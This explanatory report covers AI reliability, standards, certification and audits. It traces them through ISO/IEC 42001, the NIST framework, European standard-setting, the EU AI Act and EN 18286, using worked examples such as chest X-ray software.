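# Standards, certification and auditing for reliable AI, and how far industry uses them

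## What standards, certificates and audits are meant to do for AI

Industries usually use standards, certification and auditing to give outsiders grounds to rely on things they cannot check themselves. A standard is a document, agreed by experts, that sets out what a good product or a well-run organisation must do. In certification, an independent body examines the maker and attests in writing that it meets those requirements. In an audit, auditors examine the evidence behind the maker's claims. Airlines, food producers and listed companies all work under some version of this system. A hospital or bank that buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a similar need, because it sees the system's outputs but rarely the training data, the failed tests or the reasoning behind the decision to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI nonetheless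 receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and they argue for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

### Reliability, and how it differs from safety

An AI system is reliable if it consistently behaves as intended under the conditions in which people use it. The international vocabulary for AI, quoted in a draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards, similarly defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A system that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent but does not behave as intended. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ties reliability to a period of time and a set of conditions. It distinguishes reliability from accuracy, which is the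 closeness of results to the true values, and from robustness, which is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances change.

A high average score on a test is weak evidence of reliability, because it doesn't show whether a system fails at the same tasks each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the consistency of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating tools such as web browsers and databases. They run each task several times and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both average 90 per cent. One solves the same nine tasks in ten on every run and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 90 per cent chance of success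 on every task, so its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail at any task on any run.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness, for instance to a reworded instruction or a broken tool, and predictability, which is roughly whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reliability improved far less than accuracy. It rose moderately on a set of simulated customer-service tasks and barely on a set of open-ended assistant tasks. They used only these two sets of tasks, with one software set-up on each, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere.

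Safety is different from reliability. NIST considers a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A film recommender can be erratic without endangering anyone, while a model that dependably helps anyone plan a cyberattack is reliable but dangerous. Even when considering only accidents, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99 times in 100 and does catastrophic harm the other time would otherwise look excellent.

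### The chain from standard to audit

A standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements or recommended practice. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Some standards cover a product and how well it performs, while management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes.

Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that something meets stated requirements. The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint text of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and it turns on who does the checking:

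- In a first-party check, the maker or owner examines its own product or organisation.
- In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest does so, such as a customer or a public purchasing agency.
- In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the maker and has no user's interest either.

The type of check depends on who controls it. A company that hires a consultant to run its internal audit has still carried out a first-party check, because the consultant works on its behalf and under its direction. In the same vocabulary, the resulting statement is called a declaration when a maker issues it about itself and a certification when a third party issues it.

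A buyer who relies on a certificate must trust the certifier. Accreditation supports that trust by having another independent body attest that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so no company can truthfully call itself "certified by ISO". A certificate is not a legal guarantee. Its validity depends on repeated checks, called surveillance, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it.

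An audit is a systematic check of claims or practices against criteria fixed beforehand, based on evidence and ending in a reported conclusion. Certifiers use audits to decide whether to grant a certificate, but an audit can also lead only to a report to a board or a regulator. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system does, although Brundage and colleagues also use the word for analysis of the organisation. An evaluation might show that a model answers 92 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly. An auditor would treat that figure as one piece of evidence and would ask whether the company tested the model it actually sells, who chose the questions, and what happened to the results of tests on which the model did worse. Audits differ considerably in how much confidence they support, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade them.

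### One tool followed through the chain

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags the suspicious ones, so that a radiologist looks at those first. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how standards for such a product could work in two layers. A general AI standard would require the company to state what the tool is for and under what conditions it works, document its data, and keep logs. The company would also have to list hazards, such as a missed tumour or so many false alarms that radiologists stop paying attention, and link each hazard to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. A general standard cannot sensibly set the acceptable error rate, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. A second document, for clinical tools, would therefore set a minimum sensitivity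 (the share of diseased patients whose images the tool flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients whose images it leaves alone). It would also require the tool's confidence estimates to stay reliable across demographic groups.

Bisconti and Galisai want the clinical document to tie its thresholds to stated ranges of prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Prevalence affects how often a tool's flags are right, even when the software and its error rates stay the same. Suppose a tool has 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 190 of them and 80 healthy people, so about 70 per cent of its flags are right. In a screening programme where 20 of every 1,000 are ill, it flags 19 of them and 98 healthy people, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. A radiologist who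 found the tool dependable in the clinic might reasonably stop heeding it in the screening programme.

A product certificate for this tool would confirm that a particular version, used for a particular purpose, met the requirements when the certifier examined it. A management-system certificate would confirm that the company has working procedures for handling hazards, updates and complaints, but a hospital could not learn from it how many tumours the tool misses. Accreditation would confirm that the certifier is competent to make either assessment.

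An auditor would start with a claim, such as 95 per cent sensitivity for both women and men, and trace it back to the records. The auditor would check whether any test images also appeared in the training data, whether the test set includes enough women to support the figure, and whether the version now running in hospitals is the one the company tested. The auditor might also trace one hazard from the company's list to its safeguard and test, then check a sample of logged cases. The auditor could also rerun the evaluation, though many AI systems give slightly different outputs each time. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that a repeat test should aim for measured properties that stay stable within a stated margin, not for identical outputs.

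### The economics of hidden quality

The economic case for the chain goes back to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, which *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarises. Sellers know whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Sellers of good cars may then leave the market, even though buyers would have paid a fair price for a car they knew to be sound.

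The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose a reliable system is worth 100 to a buyer, an unreliable one is worth 40, and half the systems on sale are reliable. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average, 70. If a reliable system costs 80 to make, its maker loses 10 on every sale and withdraws it. Only unreliable systems remain, and the price drops to 40. Even though nobody has lied or acted foolishly, buyer and seller together miss out on a gain of 20 for each withdrawn system, the difference between its value and its cost.

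*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI and gives the general formula. If a share λ of the systems is unreliable, a buyer who is indifferent to risk pays at most (1 − λ) times the value of a reliable system plus λ times the value of an unreliable one. With the numbers above, that is 100 − 60λ, which falls below 80 once λ exceeds one third. Reliable makers then start to leave, which raises λ and lowers the price again.

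A certificate can repair the market without being perfect, provided that it separates reliable systems from unreliable ones well enough and costs the maker little enough. Suppose that half of 200 systems are reliable, and that a certifier passes every reliable system and mistakenly passes a quarter of the others. Of the 125 certified systems, 100 are reliable, so an informed buyer will pay 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. The reliable maker covers its costs of 80 and has 8 left over to pay for certification. If the certifier mistakenly passes half of the unreliable systems instead, the price of a certified system falls to 80, which leaves nothing to pay the certifier, and the scheme fails.

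Real buyers don't behave as neatly as the formula predicts. Erlei and colleagues had 330 people make 30 judgements each, on skin lesions, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each judgement, participants could decide alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Participants with no information about quality used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. An accuracy label improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, even though a third of the bad systems also carried a high score. Participants who could see exactly which systems were good still delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions to them, and earned about a fifth less than if they had always done so. Because prices were fixed,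 the experiment tested how buyers use information but not whether good sellers leave the market.

Defects in AI can also stay hidden longer than those in a used car, which the owner usually discovers. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, borrow two terms from management research for qualities that are harder to see. Credence attributes show up only as a trend over many observations. For example, a single patient cannot tell that an X-ray tool does worse on people like her, but someone who collects thousands of cases can. Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly a company tested the tool before release, cannot be observed from outside at all, so an outsider needs access to the company to check them. Brundage and colleagues see conditions that could produce Akerlof's problem among the developers of the most capable models, where careful companies bear the cost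 of safety work and less careful ones can make similar claims while spending less.

### The proposals of 2019 to 2021

Proposals to build this chain for AI developed over about two years. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, proposed working through the existing international standards bodies, which had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Trade treaties, government purchasing rules and market pressure could give nominally voluntary standards some force. ISO and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had begun work on AI standards, but Cihon found the leading AI research organisations that worried most about risk "conspicuously absent" from it. He also doubted that market forces would ever be enough to produce standards for fundamental research, which is far removed from commercial products.

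By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether a company kept to them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by people from AI companies, universities and research institutes, called for developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. The first of its ten recommendations was a task force to work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The paper argued that developers have fair reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and easily misused systems from the public, and that an auditor with privileged access could check a claim without exposing any of these. It acknowledged that no established techniques for auditing AI existed yet, and it left open who should pay.

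A year later, Cihon and colleagues examined certification and warned that a scheme can fail in two ways. A certificate may misdescribe what it covers, as when an X-ray tool is certified without meeting the required sensitivity. Or the criteria may do little to serve their purpose, as when the tool meets the required sensitivity but is tested on unusually easy images. They reviewed seven programmes and proposals, several of which had not been put into practice. None certified the processes by which an organisation manages AI. Malta's government had gone further than most by opening a voluntary scheme in the summer of 2020, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors, but nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote.

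## How AI standards are written and what they require

Many of the international standards for AI come from a single committee, SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) counted 31 published standards and 35 in preparation. One of the committee's working groups deals with trustworthiness (*Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, 2025). The committee's members are countries, each represented by one national standards body, such as AFNOR for France or BSI for the United Kingdom. Companies, universities and campaign groups take part through their national body.

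### From proposal to revision

A standard starts as a proposal, and the national bodies on the committee have three months under ISO rules to vote on whether to take it up. A majority must approve the project, and at least five bodies must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group and write a working draft, and they can circulate new versions until they are satisfied (ISO, 2020). The parent committee then either opens a committee stage, in which national bodies comment on the text and try to settle their differences, or sends the draft straight to the enquiry stage.

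At the enquiry stage, every member country can vote and comment. A British hospital physicist who thinks a clause is unworkable would write to BSI, which might submit the objection as a British comment with a proposed rewording. The committee must review and respond to the comments. Under ISO's long-standing rule, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, the revised text goes to one more vote before publication. National bodies review a published standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

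The procedure aims at consensus, which ISO and the IEC take to mean the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, not unanimity. A national body can appeal a committee's decision. The current rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), is the first to apply one common set of procedures to both organisations.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also put a draft through a public enquiry and a vote of national bodies. When a standard is meant to support an EU law, they begin work after a request from the European Commission, and the standard has an extra annex that links each requirement to the legal provision it serves, according to Bisconti and Galisai. Adopted international standards made up 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's in late 2023, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which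 campaigns against corporate lobbying. The people who shape an international standard may therefore also shape the European version.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Drafters argue over verbs because only "shall" creates a duty. In the convention that Bisconti and Galisai set out, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a standard for the chest X-ray software contains the sentence "the provider shall test each new version on images from every supported scanner", a provider that skips one scanner does not conform. If the sentence used "should", that provider would still conform. "The provider may use an outside laboratory" gives permission, and "a new scanner can reduce accuracy" states a possibility.

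A certifier can refuse a certificate when a requirement, marked by "shall", is not met, but not when a recommendation, marked by "should", is not met. An anonymous expert who sits on both the international and the European AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money", and that lobbying had often kept international texts at the level of recommendations. This is one person's account, but it explains why changing one word can hold up a meeting.

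### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is SC 42's management-system standard for AI, and companies can seek certification against it. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the standard follows a common template for management systems. ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, follows the same template, so a company that already runs an information-security system can reuse much of its existing setup for policies, records and audits.

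The standard applies to organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI systems. Each organisation decides what its own management system covers. The maker of the X-ray software could include that product and leave out a chatbot it also sells, so a hospital would need to read the scope on the certificate. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities.

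The company then carries out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the risk assessment, it identifies what could keep it from meeting its AI objectives, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, and ranks the results against its own criteria. For the X-ray software, one such problem would be losing a hospital contract. In the impact assessment, the company considers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society. This would mainly cover harm such as late treatment for a patient whose tumour the software missed. The company must take the findings on patients into account when it ranks its risks.

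Next, the company decides what to do about each risk and compares its measures with the 38 controls in Annex A. The controls fall into nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for users and other interested parties, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Examples of controls are a channel through which staff can report concerns, records of where data came from, and event logs. A company doesn't have to apply all 38, but it writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has chosen and gives reasons for including or omitting each one.

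The company must also carry out internal audits at planned intervals, with auditors chosen for their impartiality, and senior managers must review the results. When the company finds that it has not met a requirement, it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, and check that its remedy worked. Suppose the company released an update without the tests its own procedures require, and the software began to miss small tumours. Besides withdrawing the update, the company would have to find out why nobody ran the tests and prevent that from happening again.

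One of the 38 controls requires the company to define how it will verify and validate a system, including the criteria, but lets the company choose those criteria. Two companies could both conform even if one accepted a sensitivity of 80 per cent and the other required 95 per cent.

Another objection came from the European Commission, which ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act because the two differ in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standard's impact assessment narrows this gap somewhat, but the company still decides how much harm to other people it will accept.

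### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, covers many of the same topics but imposes no requirements. It lists outcomes an organisation could pursue, grouped into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" covers a system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers decisions about the risks, including whether to release a system or switch it off. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has shown that the system is valid and reliable, and has documented how far that finding applies outside the conditions in which the system was developed. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

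NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST does not issue certificates for it. A company that claims to follow it may have worked through every outcome or only a handful. With ISO/IEC 42001, a customer can at least ask to see the certificate, its scope and the statement of applicability. NIST can revise its framework without an international ballot, which is faster but also lets a new government influence the text more easily. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The request did not mention the outcomes on reliability.

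### Why a pass mark is hard to write

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework deal with process and set no minimum performance for a product. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European AI standards committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gave the example of a company that completes every prescribed step against biased data and still sells a harmful system. The checklist the Commission uses to review standards for EU laws calls for requirements on the product itself and for reproducible tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices.

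SC 42 has come closest to such tests in its ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. The second part, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input within a given range, whereas an ordinary test tries only a sample. A typical property is that small changes to an input x leave the classification f(x) unchanged, so that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose components each differ from those of x by at most ε.

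A toy model shows how such a proof works. Suppose the model flags an image if 3a − 2b is above zero, where a and b are the brightness of two regions on a scale from 0 to 1. An image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 scores 0.8. If noise can shift each brightness by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so no noise of that size can remove the flag. If noise can shift each brightness by 0.2, the score can fall to −0.2, so the flag is no longer guaranteed. A real network combines millions of such sums with non-linear steps in between. Software can often still calculate limits on the output, but as networks grow, the calculation becomes slower or the limits become too loose to prove anything.

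A standard could require this proof for a stated ε and a stated set of images, and two laboratories would reach the same verdict. The proof would not show that the original flag was correct. It would also cover only small changes in brightness, but a hospital might install a new scanner or start treating a different group of patients. Bisconti and Galisai warn that small shifts in the data can cause large drops in performance.

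Open-ended tasks are even harder to test. A chatbot that summarises patient records has no short list of correct outputs, and there is no natural ε for how much a request has been reworded. Two quite different summaries may both be good, so someone has to judge them, and laboratories may judge differently. Harmful behaviour can also depend on a particular combination of instructions and software tools. Bisconti and Galisai therefore favour families of tests over a single score, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to define such tests precisely enough for independent laboratories to get similar results.

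Chance can also affect whether an AI agent passes a test. Suppose a standard requires an agent to complete at least 190 of 200 tasks (95 per cent), and the agent has the same chance of success on each. An agent with a 96 per cent chance would fail the test about 18 per cent of the time, while one with a 94 per cent chance would pass it about 34 per cent of the time. More tasks would separate them better but would cost more. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories report confidence intervals and the variation between runs.

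Even a sound test result can go out of date, because developers keep updating their models. Testing only at launch is therefore not enough, but a full test after every update may be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what a provider must monitor continuously, what it must test periodically, and which changes require a new assessment. A drafting committee would have to decide, for instance, whether a slightly different instruction to the model requires one.

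### Who writes the standards

These choices affect how much companies have to spend and how well the public is protected, so it matters who sits on the committees. CEN and CENELEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21, which does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who claimed to be involved, mostly by searching LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory's list was missing dozens of them.

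It is unclear from the official figures whether industry makes up most of the committee. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written that January, acknowledged that industry still held the majority. Two months later, a task group within the committee sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not state how many members had replied or how the questionnaire had classed consultants, and the results are on a platform that the public cannot access.

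Headcounts may be a poor guide to influence. An official in one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing. The rules on consensus and national votes should keep any one company from pushing a text through alone, but a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although a delegation leader has to present the position its national body has agreed. The European associations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests have no vote.

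The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows the limits of this influence. According to an expert on both committees, large technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt the international text for the AI Act. They had a head start because a Microsoft employee had edited that text and was also the European editor for the same subject. Other experts objected that it did not fit the Act, and the committee finally agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, but the companies did not get the text they wanted, and the committee drafted its own standard, EN 18286.

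The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal duties into specifications requires highly technical people, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. When Corporate Europe Observatory proposed that standards committees follow the same rules as the Commission's expert groups, the Commission answered that the rule against conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It also pointed out that the association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, and that the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, however, describes most members of SC 42 as generalists in standardisation without deep technical knowledge of AI. It recommends that government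 AI safety institutes advise them, partly to prevent capture by industry.

These claims are hard to check because CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents to outsiders, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, but by then the working group has made most of its choices. Even the Commission, which sends officials to the meetings as observers, can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

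In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should be able to see the minutes, working papers and experts' affiliations. The Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until the finished standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the documents they produce. In a letter that April, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the EU's Court of Justice had required access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

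Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their texts before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested how. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21's membership is balanced, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and were not the subject of the complaint.

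*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a European Commission proposal to replace the EU's law on standard-setting with one that adds requirements on transparency and inclusivity. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on it.

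## How European law uses standards to show compliance

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Article 15, for example, calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and for consistent performance throughout a system's life, but gives no figures. Without a standard, the maker of the chest X-ray software would have to decide whether a sensitivity of 90 per cent is appropriate, and a regulator might later disagree. An approved standard would give both the same text to work from.

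A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. The X-ray software is high-risk for this reason, since it is a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, hiring, access to credit and policing.

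### From legal requirement to presumption

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain what EU product law calls essential requirements. They state the results a provider must achieve, or the hazards it must deal with, but not the technical means of doing so. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas. Seven concern properties of the system and its data, such as logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The others are risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

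The joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards, and the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because public authorities must now disprove conformity.

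If the provider of the program that ranks job applicants follows a cited standard on logging, it does not have to argue that its logs are adequate. An official who doubts them must show that the provider departed from the standard, or that the logs fall short of the law even though the provider followed it. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following the logging standard would not help the provider against a complaint about accuracy.

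Providers don't have to use harmonised standards. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, lists the alternatives: other standards, the provider's own technical solution, or "common specifications", which the Commission adopts itself. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on its own in-house method, based on a detailed risk assessment. Such a company must record which essential requirements it has not met through cited standards or common specifications, justify the measures it chose, and supply objective evidence for each one. Using a cited standard avoids much of this work and most of the legal uncertainty.

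### Which systems need an outside check

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, credit, education and policing, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", a first-party check by the provider. High-risk AI systems in these areas therefore do not need to be inspected by an independent body before they go on sale.

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the essential requirements, and it confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can later demand the documents and impose fines, but no outsider has to see the documents before the system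 is used.

The eighth area, biometrics, includes face recognition at a distance and emotion recognition. For these systems, the provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the essential requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates for third-party conformity assessment. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, can require further tests, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

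For products under Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. A product is high-risk by this route only if that law already requires a third-party assessment, so an outside check is normal. A notified body would therefore examine the X-ray software. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside check by applying harmonised standards, but the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's essential requirements.

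Standards therefore affect who checks a system as well as what they check. Once the relevant standards exist, a maker of face-recognition software can apply them and assess its own compliance. This is reasonable if the standards contain tests that different people would score the same way. If they mostly prescribe procedures and let the provider set its own thresholds, the public loses an outside assessment and gets little in return.

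### What EN 18286 requires

So far the Commission has cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of every provider of a high-risk system. The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and cited on 14 October by Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation came almost three and a half years after the Commission's request.

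The October 2025 draft shows how the standard works, although CEN and CENELEC changed some clause numbers and details before publication. The draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a program that ranks job applicants quickly but discriminates against older ones would be of poor quality, even if the recruiter using it were satisfied.

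A company that sells such a program would first list the AI systems its quality management system covers and the legal requirements for each. It would then write a compliance strategy stating how it will meet every essential requirement. It must also run a risk management system aimed at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft separates these risks from risks to the management system itself, such as a shortage of qualified staff.

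The company must also make a specific role accountable for approving risk control measures. It can outsource tasks but remains responsible for them. It must write documentation suitable for auditors and keep it available for notified bodies and authorities.

The company's duties continue after the sale. Suppose customers find that the program marks down applicants who took time off to care for children. As under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must deal with the fault and its cause. It must also establish how serious the fault is and whether its other products share it, and inform those concerned, who may include the authorities and employers using the program. If an investigation into a serious incident finds the quality management system inadequate, the company must review that system without waiting for the next scheduled review.

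Some protections in the draft are optional, so a company could conform without them. An annex says providers "should" consult the people a system could harm, starting before design begins. The draft says only that a provider "can" set up a confidential channel for staff to report concerns.

The draft's Annex ZA, the table that links its clauses to the law, shows which parts of the Act a provider can rely on it for. These are some of the rows:

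| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Clause in the draft | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(f) | Managing data | 8.5 | None stated |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1 | Only with a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(h) and Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | None stated |
| Article 17(1)(i) | Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | None stated |
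| Article 17(2) | Adjusting the system to the provider's size | None | Not covered |

Following clause 8.1 is not enough on its own, because the provider must also show that its risk management complies with Article 9, for which the Commission has not yet cited a standard. The table includes only one sentence of the essential requirements, the one in Article 11 on drawing up technical documentation. Following EN 18286 in full therefore gives a provider no presumption that its system is accurate or robust, that its training data are suitable, or that a human can oversee it properly.

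EN 18286 covers little of the AI Act, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in announcing that "This standard changes everything." The consumer association ANEC, which took part in the drafting from the beginning, expects the standard to strengthen safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). It may well do so, since companies that investigate and report their failures are likely to build better products.

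### The standards still in preparation

The other standards that the Commission requested were still in development in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated that month. The draft of EN 18286 shows which parts of the law the main ones should cover. prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9, and prEN 18284 covers data quality and governance under Article 10. Part 1 of prEN 18229 covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. Part 2 covers accuracy and robustness under Article 15, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity under the same article.

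Several supporting documents supply methods for these standards. One deals with bias, another with logging, and two with measuring the accuracy of systems that process language or images. The document on images could help define a test for the X-ray software. Some supporting documents will have neither an Annex ZA nor a citation of their own, and will affect compliance only through the main standards that refer to them.

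The second part of prEN 18229 matters most for reliability. It is likely to be among the hardest to write, because its drafters have to turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an assessor can check for systems as different as a credit model, an exam-marking program and a medical device.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. When CEN and CENELEC missed that date, it updated its request in June and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so providers risked having to comply without any standards.

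In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before sending them to the working groups for final comments. A draft approved at public enquiry could also skip the formal vote that normally follows.

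These shortcuts weaken two safeguards. Only a handful of people did most of the writing even before the change, and a smaller drafting group concentrates influence further. When a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a serious gap that a consumer group finds during the enquiry could be corrected only after companies had begun to rely on the text. Anticipating such concerns, CEN-CENELEC pointed out that the working groups would still see every draft, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that the measures were exceptional and temporary. The Commission also checks each standard against the law before citing it, but this review need not settle every technical objection.

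Despite the shortcuts, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the Annex III duties would have begun. The Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI in products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

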